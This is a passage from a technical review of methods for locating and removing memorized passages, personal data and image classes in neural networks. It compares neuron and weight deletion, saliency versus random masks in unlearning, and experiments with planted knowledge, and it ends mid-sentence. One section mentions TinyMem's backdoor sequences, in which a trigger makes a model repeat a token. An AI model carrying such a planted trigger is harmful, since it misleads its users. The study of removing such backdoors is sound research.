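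Integrated gradients is clearly more selective than Hard Concrete only on Pythia-2.8B. On the other two models, Hard Concrete did more damage elsewhere but also removed a little more of the target. If Hard Concrete's damage grows evenly between its two settings, then at the same level of forgetting it would do about 3.1 points of damage on GPT2-XL, compared with 3.4 for integrated gradients, and 5.0 points on Pythia-6.9B, compared with 4.9. So on these two models, integrated gradients appears more selective because it removes less. Hard Concrete also needed only a fifth as many neurons.

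A model that never memorized a passage would still guess many of its tokens. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia-1B, early in training, predicted over 80 percent of the tokens in texts that it memorized. That was almost double the share for comparable texts that it did not memorize, so ordinary guessing gets somewhat more than 40 percent. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-6.9B started at 99.7 percent. Deleting 0.5 percent of its neurons lowered this to 42 percent when the neurons were selected with Hard Concrete and 67 percent with integrated gradients. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that deleting the neurons selected with integrated gradients left much of the memorization in place.

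Even so, a model at 67 percent would probably fail to recite the address unaided. A test that counts only complete recitations would score the address as forgotten, even though the model could still fill in much of it from hints.

In GPT2-XL, 0.1 percent of the neurons in each layer comes to about 300 in all. Chang and colleagues also tried deleting all 300 from a single layer. This removed less of the target passage, except in the lowest layer, where it also badly damaged the other passages. They conclude that the memory of a passage is spread over many layers, with a few important neurons in each.

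### Why testing every neuron does not win

Although one-by-one zero-out directly measures the effect of deleting each neuron, it removed less of the target than both mask methods on GPT2-XL and Pythia-2.8B, and less than integrated gradients on Pythia-2.8B. The effects of deleting neurons individually do not add up to the effect of deleting them together, and at 0.5 percent of neurons, the benchmark deletes about 1,500 from GPT2-XL at once. Chang and colleagues attribute the success of the mask methods to learning which neurons to switch off together.

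The results on planted sentences fit this explanation. With neurons ranked across the whole model, zeroing out neurons one by one recovered 57.4 percent of the planted neurons in the smallest GPT-2, slightly more than Hard Concrete. It recovered 14.7 percent in GPT2-XL and 16.4 percent in Pythia-2.8B, while Hard Concrete stayed above 45 percent in both. Larger models may have more neurons that can stand in for each other, though the experiment did not test this.

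An exhaustive search is therefore a poor standard for judging gradient scores. Running it on 500 passages in Pythia-6.9B would also take one graphics processor almost six months, and Chang and colleagues did not attempt it. Hard Concrete takes about a minute per passage.

### Why related texts disappear together

The damage to other passages is uneven, which the average loss doesn't show. When Chang and colleagues deleted the neurons that Hard Concrete chose for one mailing address in GPT2-XL, the model also lost much of its accuracy on other addresses. Deleting the neurons for a poem damaged passages from Shakespeare and the Bible. The order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets also depended on some of the same neurons. The other localization methods produced similar patterns.

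Hard Concrete's average of 4.8 points for GPT2-XL at 0.5 percent could mean a loss of about 5 points on each of 100 passages, or 48 points on ten of them and none on the rest. If the damage falls mainly on other addresses, a low average across poems, web pages and code would do little to reassure the engineer with the deletion request.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the methods may be failing to isolate neurons that belong to one passage, or that the model may use the same neurons for several related passages. They found web pages that collect quotations from different poems and books, which could have led the model to learn those texts together. If the neurons are shared, none is specific to one address, so a better score for choosing whole neurons would not solve the problem. An unlearning method could still change a shared neuron's weights so that it responds differently to that address,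 which deletion can't do.

### Deleting units until a label flips

Researchers have also used deletion to measure how concentrated a memory is. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on data in which 10 percent of the images had random wrong labels. A network can predict these labels only by memorizing them, which makes memorization easy to identify.

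For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images, they searched for the units that supported the prediction. At every step they computed the gradient of

loss on this image − average loss on a random batch

and zeroed the unit with the largest gradient. A unit here is a whole channel in a convolutional layer or a single weight in a linear layer. They then recomputed the gradient in the damaged network and repeated the process until the prediction changed. To keep the search from exploiting tiny weaknesses in the classifier, they averaged its predictions over five noisy copies of the image.

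Mislabeled images needed 5.1 deletions on average, and correctly labeled ones needed 15.7. Deleting the units for a mislabeled image also left accuracy on the rest of the training set about 10 percent higher than deleting those for a correctly labeled one. The units were in several layers, mostly the same ones for both kinds of image. Gradients did better here than in Chang and colleagues' work, probably in part because the search recomputes the gradient after each deletion, so a backup unit's importance would show up once the first unit was gone.

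But a few deletions can also be enough when the model only weakly favors the wrong label. A picture of a frog labeled as a truck still has the features of a frog. Losing a few units might let those features determine the prediction, even if many other units also supported the wrong label. The number of deletions needed therefore depends on how easily the prediction flips as well as on how concentrated the memory is.

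In a more direct test of storage, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its untrained state, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, the network again predicted the wrong labels of the mislabeled images with nearly 100 percent accuracy, so the other layers must already have contained the information. Deleting the layer would have destroyed these predictions even if it held none of the wrong labels, because the network needs a working layer in that position. If accuracy does not return after retraining, the original layer did not necessarily hold the labels, because retraining may have produced a different solution.

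### Deleting weights instead of neurons

A neuron's value vector contains thousands of weights, and deleting the neuron removes them all. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) compared the five neuron-deleting methods that Chang and colleagues used with six that delete individual weights. They built TinyMem, a collection of small models trained on number sequences or Wikipedia text, with altered sequences mixed into the training data. Some alterations were random noise, and others were backdoors, in which a trigger makes the model output one fixed token repeatedly.

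A four-layer model trained on number sequences memorized 34.7 percent of the noisy ones. Deleting the neurons chosen by one-by-one zero-out reduced this to 29.3 percent. Deleting those chosen by integrated gradients reduced it to 0.6 percent, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences from 97.0 to 87.7 percent. None of the neuron methods reduced memorization of backdoors in the Wikipedia model.

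For Pythia, Sakarvadia and colleagues dropped integrated gradients and one-by-one zero-out because they needed too much time or memory. They did test Durable, which adds up gradients over the memorized sequences and deletes the weights with the largest totals in each layer. This is close to plain gradient saliency followed by deletion. They also tested Greedy, an iterative gradient search taken from Maini and colleagues. Subnet learns a mask over weights, and BalancedSubnet adds a penalty for choosing weights that the model needs for other text. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B:

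| Method | What it deletes | Memorized sequences (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | nothing | 53.5 | 22.0 |
| Activations | neurons | 8.9 | 27.9 |
| Hard Concrete | neurons | 8.7 | 31.8 |
| Durable | weights | 6.9 | 35.5 |
| Greedy | weights | 4.4 | 32.4 |
| Subnet | weights | 9.9 | 30.1 |
| BalancedSubnet | weights | 9.1 | 23.0 |

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that weight-based methods remove memorization better than neuron-based ones, but the table supports a narrower conclusion when general performance is also considered. Activations, which deletes whole neurons, left about as much memorization as Subnet, which deletes weights, and did less damage to general performance. BalancedSubnet also deletes weights but adds a penalty for weights that other text depends on. The penalty cut the rise in perplexity from 8.1 to 1.0 without increasing memorization. Protecting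 performance on other text seems to matter more here than whether a method deletes weights or neurons.

Durable removed slightly more memorization than BalancedSubnet but raised perplexity by 13.5. The weights with large gradients on the memorized text were ones the model needed for that text and for much else. Chang and colleagues tested whether removing one memorized sequence affected others, but this experiment did not, so BalancedSubnet's low perplexity doesn't show that it could remove one address and keep the rest.

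### Scores that use the training history

The usual gradient scores use only the finished model. Eichin and colleagues instead estimate how much each weight contributed to learning a passage, using copies of Pythia saved during training. For each copy, they simulate a training step that includes the passage. They multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the step, and add up the products across the copies. A weight scores highly if training on the passage moved it in a direction that made the passage more likely.

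Eichin and colleagues first zeroed the weights with the highest gradient scores, which were in the token embeddings. Performance on ordinary text broke down along with memorization. Although training on the passages had changed the embeddings a great deal, deleting them did not remove the passages selectively.

With the embeddings excluded, zeroing no more than about 20,000 of Pythia-1B's roughly one billion weights stopped it from reciting the sampled passages. Loss on the comparison texts rose by less than 0.1 in the smaller interventions. At first sight, this is far more precise than Hard Concrete.

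The model had not memorized the comparison texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could still recite other memorized passages after the deletions. The deletions stopped recitation across the whole sample, and in models of up to one billion weights, intervening on a single attention head was enough to do this. One head is unlikely to store dozens of different passages. It more plausibly does something that recitation in general requires, such as helping the model use a passage's prefix to find the continuation. Zeroing the head to remove one person's address might therefore stop the model from reciting anything else it has memorized.

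Other deletions have the same effect without any search for the memorized text, so many different kinds of damage can evidently make recitation fail. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads that seemed redundant for ordinary language modeling cut verbatim reproduction by 44 to 94 percent across three models. Different ways of choosing redundant heads selected different sets. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reports that Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced memorization by switching off attention in the highest layers, whereas Eichin and colleagues found that the lowest layers contributed most.

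### Does zeroing remove a memory or break the network?

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls causal tests, including ablation, the "gold standard" for localization. However, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that zeroing part of a network can put it into a state it never enters in normal use. Performance may then fall because later layers receive unfamiliar input, even if the deleted part did nothing important.

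Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every text. It carries almost no information about the text, but training has adjusted the later layers to a constant of about 5. Setting the neuron to zero removes that constant and may damage every output. Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average, would keep the constant and remove only the small variation. Activation patching replaces the activation with the neuron's value on another text. Hanna and colleagues prefer patching because the model really produces the inserted value, though they know of no equivalent for weights.

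Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only zeroing, but their design answers part of the objection. If deletion simply broke the network, recall of the other memorized passages should have fallen about as much as recall of the target. It fell much less, and deleting the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, so general damage can't explain the difference. But zeroing a neuron that is unusually active on the target changes its activity most on that text. Some of the target's extra loss could come from disruption specific to that passage.

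Repeating the test with other replacement values would help to settle this. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses zeros, averages and values from contrasting texts to check the connections involved in recitation. Eichin and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced the chosen weights with the mean of their group instead of zero, so their result is less likely to depend on the choice of zero.

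Several replacement methods can give similar results and still all disrupt the model beyond removing information. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) studies language models in which one part receives a broadcast signal and also has its own memory. One of these models answered 404 of 512 questions correctly. It answered only 140 correctly when the signal was set to zero, 118 when it was replaced with an average signal and about 114 when it was replaced with a signal from a different case. All three results indicated that the signal was necessary, but an ideal predictor using only the receiver's memory would be expected to answer 238 correctly, so the missing information can't explain the full drop in any of them.

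*Memorization Sinks* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that the damage from deleting neurons may not show what those neurons stored. It divides the neurons in each feed-forward layer into two groups. During training, repeated passages could change only the memorization neurons, and all other text could change only the rest. Even so, deleting the memorization neurons harmed performance on held-out text more and more as training went on. The other neurons had learned while the memorization neurons were active, and apparently came to depend on them. An experimenter who saw only the damage might have concluded that the memorization neurons stored general language ability, although ordinary text had never changed them.

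## Replacing the saliency mask with a random one

A saliency mask is worth computing only if it gives a better result than a random mask. Deleting weights can't test this, because the weights a model needs are not necessarily the best ones to update.

A complete unlearning method may succeed for reasons other than its choice of weights. The loss pushes the model away from the unwanted answers, and training on the retain set repairs some of the damage. Freezing half of the weights also limits how far the model can move, whichever half is frozen. Comparing a masked method with its unmasked version can't separate this limit from the choice of weights, because the mask changes both how many weights move and which ones. Replacing the saliency mask with a random mask of the same size changes only which weights move.

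### What SalUn and WAGLE reported

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn mainly on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They unlearned a random tenth or half of the training images and compared the result with a retrained model on four measures. One of these uses a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether it trained on a given image. These are the results, in percent, for forgetting half of the images:

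| Measure | Retrained | Random labels, no mask | Random labels, SalUn's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on forget images | 7.91 | 4.80 | 7.75 |
| Accuracy on retained images | 100.00 | 99.55 | 94.28 |
| Accuracy on test images | 91.72 | 91.31 | 89.29 |
| Forget images that the attack takes for unseen | 19.29 | 41.95 | 16.99 |
| Average gap to retraining | 0 | 6.65 | 2.65 |

The paper's abstract reports a 0.2 percent gap to exact unlearning on CIFAR-10, which is apparently the 0.16-point gap in the first row. The average gap across all four measures is 2.65 points, and 1.15 points when only a tenth of the images must be unlearned.

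The mask did bring the average closer to retraining, but only because of the attack results. Without a mask, the attack classified far too many forget images as unseen, probably because training on wrong labels made the model's predictions for them unusually uncertain. On the other three measures combined, the masked model was further from retraining than the unmasked one. It lost more than 5 points of accuracy on the retained images, while the unmasked model lost less than half a point. The main argument for localized unlearning is that it protects other knowledge, but in this experiment the masked model kept less of it.

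Fan and colleagues also added the mask to fine-tuning on the retain set. When the model was trained to forget a tenth of the images, adding the mask raised the error rate on forget images from 0.63 to 5.33 percent and lowered accuracy on retained images from 99.88 to 96.06 percent. Freezing half of the weights should make fine-tuning change the model less, so the two runs probably differed in more than the mask. The researchers used separate search ranges for the learning rates of the masked and unmasked methods, and for SalUn they also searched over mask sizes from 10 to 90 percent. Some of SalUn's advantage may therefore come from tuning.

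None of these classification results includes a random mask. Fan and colleagues used one only with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which they trained to forget airplanes. With the random mask, the model produced noise when prompted for an airplane, and its pictures of some other classes were poorer. They show sample images but report no scores for the random mask, so it is hard to know how typical the samples are. When they unlearned a whole class of images, a method without any saliency score matched SalUn's average gap to retraining of 0.56 points. That method uses a penalty that drives weights toward zero.

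WAGLE's experiments on language models have better controls. Jia and colleagues combined three unlearning losses with several ways of restricting the update, including a random mask, a mask based on the size of the weights, and low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added weights. WAGLE's mask did better than the random one on average over three runs.

However, they summarize each method by averaging four forgetting measures and, separately, six retention measures. Before any unlearning, the model scores 0.24 for forgetting and 0.90 for retention on the task of forgetting facts about fictional authors. Stopping a method earlier would usually lower its forgetting score and raise its retention score, so a comparison at one stopping point can favor a mask merely because of how far the update went.

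WAGLE's score also includes a setting, γ, and Jia and colleagues used very different values of it for different tasks. A random mask has no such setting, so if they chose γ by looking at the unlearning results, WAGLE had more chances to do well than the random-mask control, including on hazardous knowledge.

### The same unlearning run with different masks

To isolate the mask, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, kept everything else in SalUn fixed. They started from the same ResNet-18 and used the same loss, learning rate and ten passes over the data. In each run they unlearned one whole class of images, and they varied only which weights could change:

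- the half with the largest forget gradients, as in SalUn
- a random half
- all of them
- the half with the highest Fisher scores, which average squared gradients

The experiment covered all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 finer categories, and each run was repeated with three random seeds.

The saliency mask, the random mask and the unmasked update all reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0 percent. But a classifier can stop predicting "cat" while its internal features still separate cats from other classes. Habbati and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker with five images of the forgotten class. The attacker averages the model's features for these images, then assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average. Recovery is the percentage of new images from the forgotten class that are assigned to it.

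| Model | Recovery on CIFAR-10 (%) | Recovery on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Saliency mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of mask made almost no difference, and unlearning failed just as badly with either one. Recovery stayed within about a point of the original model's and more than 50 points above the retrained model's. If this loss can't remove the class from the features no matter which weights it updates, even an ideal mask would have done no better on this measure.

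### Testing for equivalence

Habbati and colleagues use a pair of one-sided tests to check whether the two masks are equivalent. An ordinary significance test would show little, because it can fail to find a difference simply because the experiment was too small. One of their tests checks whether the true difference between the masks' averages could be as low as −5 percentage points, and the other whether it could be as high as +5. If the data rule out both, the masks count as equivalent within a 5-point margin. They fixed this margin in advance, slightly above the 3 to 4 points by which recovery on CIFAR-10 varies between random seeds.

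On CIFAR-10, saliency and random masks differ by 0.6 points on average and are statistically equivalent (p < 0.001). On CIFAR-100, they differ by 1.2 points, which is also well inside the margin, but the test is inconclusive (p = 0.08) because the results vary so much by class. Averaged over the seeds, recovery with the saliency mask was about 12 points lower than with the random mask for bicycles and 11 points higher for dolphins. With only ten classes, the 90 percent confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −5.8 to 3.5 points, just crossing the margin. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes to settle the question.

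A second measure, the linear probe, varies much less. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's frozen features, using labeled images from every class, and its score is how many images of the forgotten class it recognizes. Scores for the saliency and random masks differ by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 on CIFAR-100, and are equivalent on both datasets according to the test.

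A margin of 5 points is generous for the probe, though, because it is almost as wide as the gap between SalUn and retraining. On CIFAR-10, the probe recognizes 98.0 percent of the forgotten images after SalUn and 91.8 percent after retraining. On CIFAR-100, it recognizes 92.5 and 87.4 percent. The differences between the saliency and random masks are less than a tenth of that gap, which is better evidence that the masks are interchangeable.

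### The replacement labels may not have been random

Habbati and colleagues also recorded which wrong class the unlearned models predicted. On CIFAR-10, the most common wrong prediction for each class was the same with the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask. For example, most airplanes were classified as automobiles, most automobiles as birds, and most birds as cats. They attribute this to the geometry of the features, in which images move to a neighboring class.

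But in all ten cases the wrong class is the next one in alphabetical order, with truck, the last class, wrapping around to airplane. The unmasked update follows the same order for nine of the ten CIFAR-100 classes, so pears are classified as pickup trucks and tanks as telephones. Labels drawn at random from the other classes, as the paper describes, would hardly ever produce this pattern. More likely, the code gave every image of the forgotten class the next label in the list.

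The comparison between masks would still be valid despite such an error, since every mask faced the same labels, but the amount of recoverable information might be different. Training the model to label every cat as a deer doesn't push it to separate one cat from another, so their features can stay together. Labels that varied from image to image might have spread those features further apart, so the 93 percent recovery could overstate how much information SalUn leaves behind.

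### Does gradient concentration explain the result?

Habbati and colleagues propose that the masks perform alike because the gradient is concentrated in the last part of the network. Before any masking, the final two blocks and the output layer contain about 92 percent of the squared forget gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81 percent on CIFAR-100. They argue that most of the update ends up there whichever weights a mask selects.

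Most of the update lands late in the network, mainly because ResNet-18 has most of its weights there. The paper's breakdown of the saliency mask by layer implies that the final two blocks and the output layer hold about 94 percent of the weights. If the squared gradient were spread evenly over all the weights, 94 percent of it would be in those layers, slightly more than the measured 92 percent. The saliency mask selects a larger share of the weights in the early layers, with 67 percent in the first block and only 48 percent in the last.

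A simpler explanation is that updating half of the weights, spread over every layer, is more than enough to bring the loss down. A mask this large also limits how much better saliency can do than random selection. Smaller masks would be a harder test. Habbati and colleagues tried masks of 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent and found no consistent advantage for saliency, but they compared them on only three classes per dataset.

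They also measured how far the saliency masks for two classes overlap, by dividing the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Two random halves share a quarter of the weights and together cover three quarters, so by chance the overlap is 1/3. On CIFAR-10 the actual overlap between classes averaged 0.397. The specificity index expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

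(0.397 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.096

On CIFAR-100 it is 0.107. Habbati and colleagues conclude from these low values that SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it has to forget.

The index is 1 for identical masks and 0 for unrelated ones, so a value near 0.1 means that the masks differ almost as much as random ones. An overlap of 0.397 means that two masks share 57 percent of their weights, compared with 50 percent by chance. Masks computed from the same images with scrambled labels share about 80 percent, so the selection depends heavily on the images used.

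Some of the difference between the classes' masks may be noise, since many gradients in a fully trained network are close to zero and their ranking may be unstable. Comparing two masks computed from separate images of the same class would show how much of the difference is noise. In any case, SalUn selected quite different weights for different classes, and a random selection worked just as well.

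### Forcing the update into the early layers

In a further experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the output layer and allowed changes only in the earlier layers, which hold 24.8 percent of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 percent in all 60 runs. Unlearning took a little longer, typically two or three passes over the data instead of one on CIFAR-100. So the procedure can stop the model from predicting a class without changing the layers where most of the gradient is, because changing the early layers changes the input to the later ones.

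The two measures of leftover information gave different results. The linear probe recognized about as many forgotten images as after SalUn, 96.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 92.2 percent on CIFAR-100. The five-image attack recovered 59.0 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 25.5 percent after SalUn. Which layers the update reaches can therefore greatly affect recovery, at least with this attack. But the saliency score did not cause SalUn's lower recovery, because a random mask also reaches the last block and did equally well.

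Habbati and colleagues warn that an auditor who ran only the five-image attack might conclude that a model had lost information it still holds. On CIFAR-100, updating the late layers lowers the attack's result to the level of a retrained model, even though the linear probe still finds the class as easily as before.

### Random value vectors in language models

Forgetting an image class differs from forgetting an address. To forget a CIFAR-10 class, which has 5,000 training images, the model only has to stop giving one label. Forgetting an address means no longer producing one particular string of tokens, while still using the same tokens in other addresses. Lee and colleagues ran a random control on a task closer to forgetting an address.

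The experiment used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, so a model can learn the answers only by training on the set. Ten percent of the questions formed the forget set, and the rest formed the retain set. The models were LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 8 billion weights, and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, with about 7 billion.

Three localization methods, WAGLE, MemFlex and Activations, scored every value vector in the feed-forward layers. In this version, Activations also takes the length of the value vector into account. Lee and colleagues then updated only the top 10 percent of vectors, or a random 10 percent, with this loss:

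L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(p/p₀))

Here p is the probability the model gives a forget-set answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is 0.5. The loss shrinks toward zero as p falls below p₀, so training pushes p down less strongly once an answer has become unlikely. The loss uses no retain data.

To avoid judging a method at one arbitrary stopping point, they unlearned each model almost completely and then mixed its weights with the original ones:

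θ_mixed = (1 − α)θ_original + αθ_unlearned

Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models that have forgotten progressively more. Each model is scored on how much of an answer it must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, it scores 0.75. Forget strength is 1 minus the average score on the forget set, and retain strength is the average score on the retain set. AUES is the area under the curve of retain strength against forget strength, so a higher value means the model retains more as it forgets.

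Their other measure, MU95, uses TOFU's own scores. It is the forget quality at the point where the model's general performance has dropped to 95 percent of its starting value. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget set. Values closer to zero mean the two models are harder to tell apart.

| Vectors updated | LLaMA3.1-8B: AUES | LLaMA3.1-8B: MU95 | OLMo2-7B: AUES | OLMo2-7B: MU95 |
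|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |

Random selection scored best on both measures in both models. The random scores are averages over three draws, and Lee and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. In a later experiment, where they knew which vectors held the knowledge, AUES differences of up to 0.018 were not statistically significant. By that rough standard, random selection, WAGLE and Activations are tied on LLaMA3.1-8B, and MemFlex is behind. On OLMo2-7B, random selection leads by at least 0.04, which is harder to attribute to chance. The result counts more against WAGLE and MemFlex because both used the retain set to choose their vectors, while random selection used no data.

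Random vectors may do better because the vectors with high scores also matter for other answers of the same kind. The retain set consists of 3,600 questions about other invented authors in the same style, so updating shared vectors would damage those answers too. Similarly, when Chang and colleagues deleted the neurons for one address, the model lost other addresses. Lee and colleagues did not test whether such damage explains their result.

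Every method scores poorly in absolute terms. The AUES scores all lie between 0.49 and 0.59, and a method that lost retained answers exactly as fast as unwanted ones would score 0.5 if the original model could recite every answer. The best MU95, −14.13, corresponds to a p-value below one in a million, so the unlearned model was still easy to distinguish from one never trained on the forget set. As with the CIFAR-10 features, the methods were compared in a setting where unlearning worked badly. Lee and colleagues deliberately left out retain data, because an engineer may not have it after deployment and because it pulled the results toward retention. With a loss that made forgetting more selective, the choice of vectors might matter more, or the retain data might make up for a poor choice.

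Lee and colleagues also had to change two of the methods, and they acknowledge that their versions may not reflect the original designs. WAGLE scores individual weights, but they averaged these scores over each value vector, so positive and negative scores can cancel and the average can hide a few important weights. They also estimated γ from the curvature of the retain loss, which may not give the value of one millionth that Jia and colleagues used for fictional authors.

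MemFlex originally selects whole modules of low-rank adapters. The adapted version selects value vectors, and its direction test excludes only those whose forget and retain gradients point almost the same way (a cosine of 0.95 or higher). The size of the forget gradient therefore probably determined most of the selection. MemFlex's low scores may reflect this choice of value vectors by gradient size more than the method Tian and colleagues designed.

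## Planting knowledge in known weights and unlearning it there

Random value vectors may do as well as high-scoring ones because the scores miss the vectors that hold the answers, in which case a better score would help. Alternatively, unlearning may work about equally well in many parts of the model, and then even a perfect score wouldn't help. Experiments on an ordinarily trained model can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows where the model's knowledge is. *LACUNA* argues that checking one localization method against another would be circular, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

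Planting the knowledge in known weights avoids this problem. Chang and colleagues used planted sentences only to test localization methods, but researchers can also apply unlearning both to the weights that hold the planted knowledge and to other weights.

### The same unlearning in the right place and elsewhere

Lee and colleagues made this comparison with LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, using TOFU's questions about invented authors:

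1. They fine-tuned the model on the 3,600 retained questions, with all weights free to change. The result serves as the gold standard.
2. They picked 10 percent of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the 400 forget questions.
3. They picked another 10 percent from the remaining vectors. Starting from the model produced in step 2, they ran the same unlearning procedure once on the planted vectors and once on the others.

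They chose 10 percent because the model then learned the forget set about as well as it did with all weights free.

In principle, this design gives the true location a large advantage. The model from step 2 differs from the gold standard only in the planted vectors, so resetting those vectors to their earlier values would restore the gold standard exactly. An update elsewhere can only compensate for the planted change.

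Suppose planting raised one number in a neuron's value vector by 3. On a question about the address, the neuron's activation is 2, so the layer's output rises by 2 × 3 = 6. Another neuron with an activation of 4 on that question can compensate if the matching number in its own vector falls by 1.5. But on a different question, where the activations are 0 and 4, the planted change has no effect and the compensating change still lowers the output by 6. Unlearning in other weights should therefore do more collateral damage, unless a combination of the other neurons' activations closely matches those of the planted neurons, which may be possible with thousands of neurons to combine.

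Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning objectives:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on the forget answers and gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forget answers, as in their comparison of random and high-scoring vectors.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know" to the original answer.
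- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget questions toward a fixed random direction.

They again scored the results with AUES, which covers the whole course of unlearning, and MU95, which measures forgetting after a 5 percent loss of general performance. Higher is better for both. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, with the true location first and the other region second:

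| Model and objective | AUES: true / elsewhere | p | MU95: true / elsewhere | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B, WGA | 0.593 / 0.586 | 0.61 | −10.00 / −10.33 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, NPO | 0.619 / 0.625 | 0.71 | −8.56 / −9.45 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, DPO | 0.492 / 0.497 | 0.66 | −13.60 / −13.26 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, RMU | 0.502 / 0.506 | 0.37 | −13.64 / −13.75 | 0.39 |
| OLMo2-7B, WGA | 0.605 / 0.609 | 0.64 | −13.77 / −13.88 | 0.56 |
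| OLMo2-7B, NPO | 0.639 / 0.638 | 0.52 | −14.33 / −14.19 | 0.72 |
| OLMo2-7B, DPO | 0.568 / 0.561 | 0.36 | −13.52 / −13.62 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B, RMU | 0.439 / 0.437 | 0.62 | −13.62 / −12.95 | 0.57 |

The true location did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons, close to the 8 expected by chance. No difference is statistically significant, and the average AUES across the eight rows differs by no more than 0.001 between the two regions.

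A test with five seeds could miss a small advantage, but no average difference in AUES exceeds 0.007. When Lee and colleagues compared localization methods on an ordinarily trained OLMo2-7B, random selection beat MemFlex by 0.074. Any AUES advantage of the true location is probably much smaller than the gaps between methods in that comparison.

The result also held for data more like what a deletion request would cover. On 2,025 synthetic personal records, including phone numbers and email addresses, NPO scored an AUES of 0.482 at the true location and 0.473 elsewhere (p = 0.44).

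### Why the true location did not win

The updates left the planted vectors far from the available solution. The gold standard would have a forget quality of 0 if measured against itself, whereas the best MU95 in the table is −8.56, a p-value below one in a thousand. None of the four objectives sets a target for the vectors. They require unwanted answers to become unlikely, or activations to move in an arbitrary direction, and many values of the planted vectors do that without resembling the earlier values.

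Lee and colleagues tested this explanation on LLaMA3.1-8B. They replaced the unlearning loss with the distance between each feed-forward layer's output and the same layer's output in the gold standard. This loss is unusable in practice because it requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. But it strongly favors the planted region, where restoring the old vectors would bring the distance to zero. Even so, randomly chosen regions reproduced the gold standard's layer outputs about as well as the planted region did. They present this result as curves without a significance test, so a modest gap remains possible.

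The settings also list a weight of 2 on retained data in step 2, so the chosen vectors apparently kept training on the retained questions while they learned the forget set. If so, they hold both the planted answers and adjustments that protect the retained ones, and unlearning there could disturb both. That would make the true location less of an advantage for an ordinary unlearning loss, though restoring the vectors' old values would still work perfectly.

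For these models, knowing where training stored the answers did not help to remove them. But the comparison tests only how much the model forgets and retains. If an update to other weights cancels the planted change without removing it, the answers might return more easily after further training. Lee and colleagues did not test relearning.

### Personal data in scattered weights

*LACUNA* includes a relearning test. It uses two open models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, and 1,200 invented people with email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. It divides the people into six groups and assigns each group its own 5 percent of the weights, chosen individually at random. The six sets of weights do not overlap, and they exclude the token embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers.

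The researchers then continued training on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data. Ordinary text could change every weight. For text about a particular person, they computed the whole gradient but set it to zero outside that person's group, so the text could change only that group's weights. Afterward they trained low-rank adapters in the last two layers to make the models answer questions. The people to forget came from three groups and the people to retain came from three others, so the true location covers 15 percent of the weights open to planting.

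Planting mixes personal data with ordinary training, so it is more realistic than freezing a finished model and adding facts to one part of it. But it still constrains the model. Both models memorized more of the personal data when all weights were free to change, and neither memorized enough to be useful when each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights.

A group's 5 percent is also a coarse location. It holds the details of about 200 people, and in the 7B model the three forget groups together cover several hundred million weights. Even if an engineer knew exactly which weights belong to each group, they still wouldn't know which ones hold one person's address.

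### Scoring where an update lands

To measure localization precision, *LACUNA* gives every weight a score for how strongly unlearning changed it. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is then

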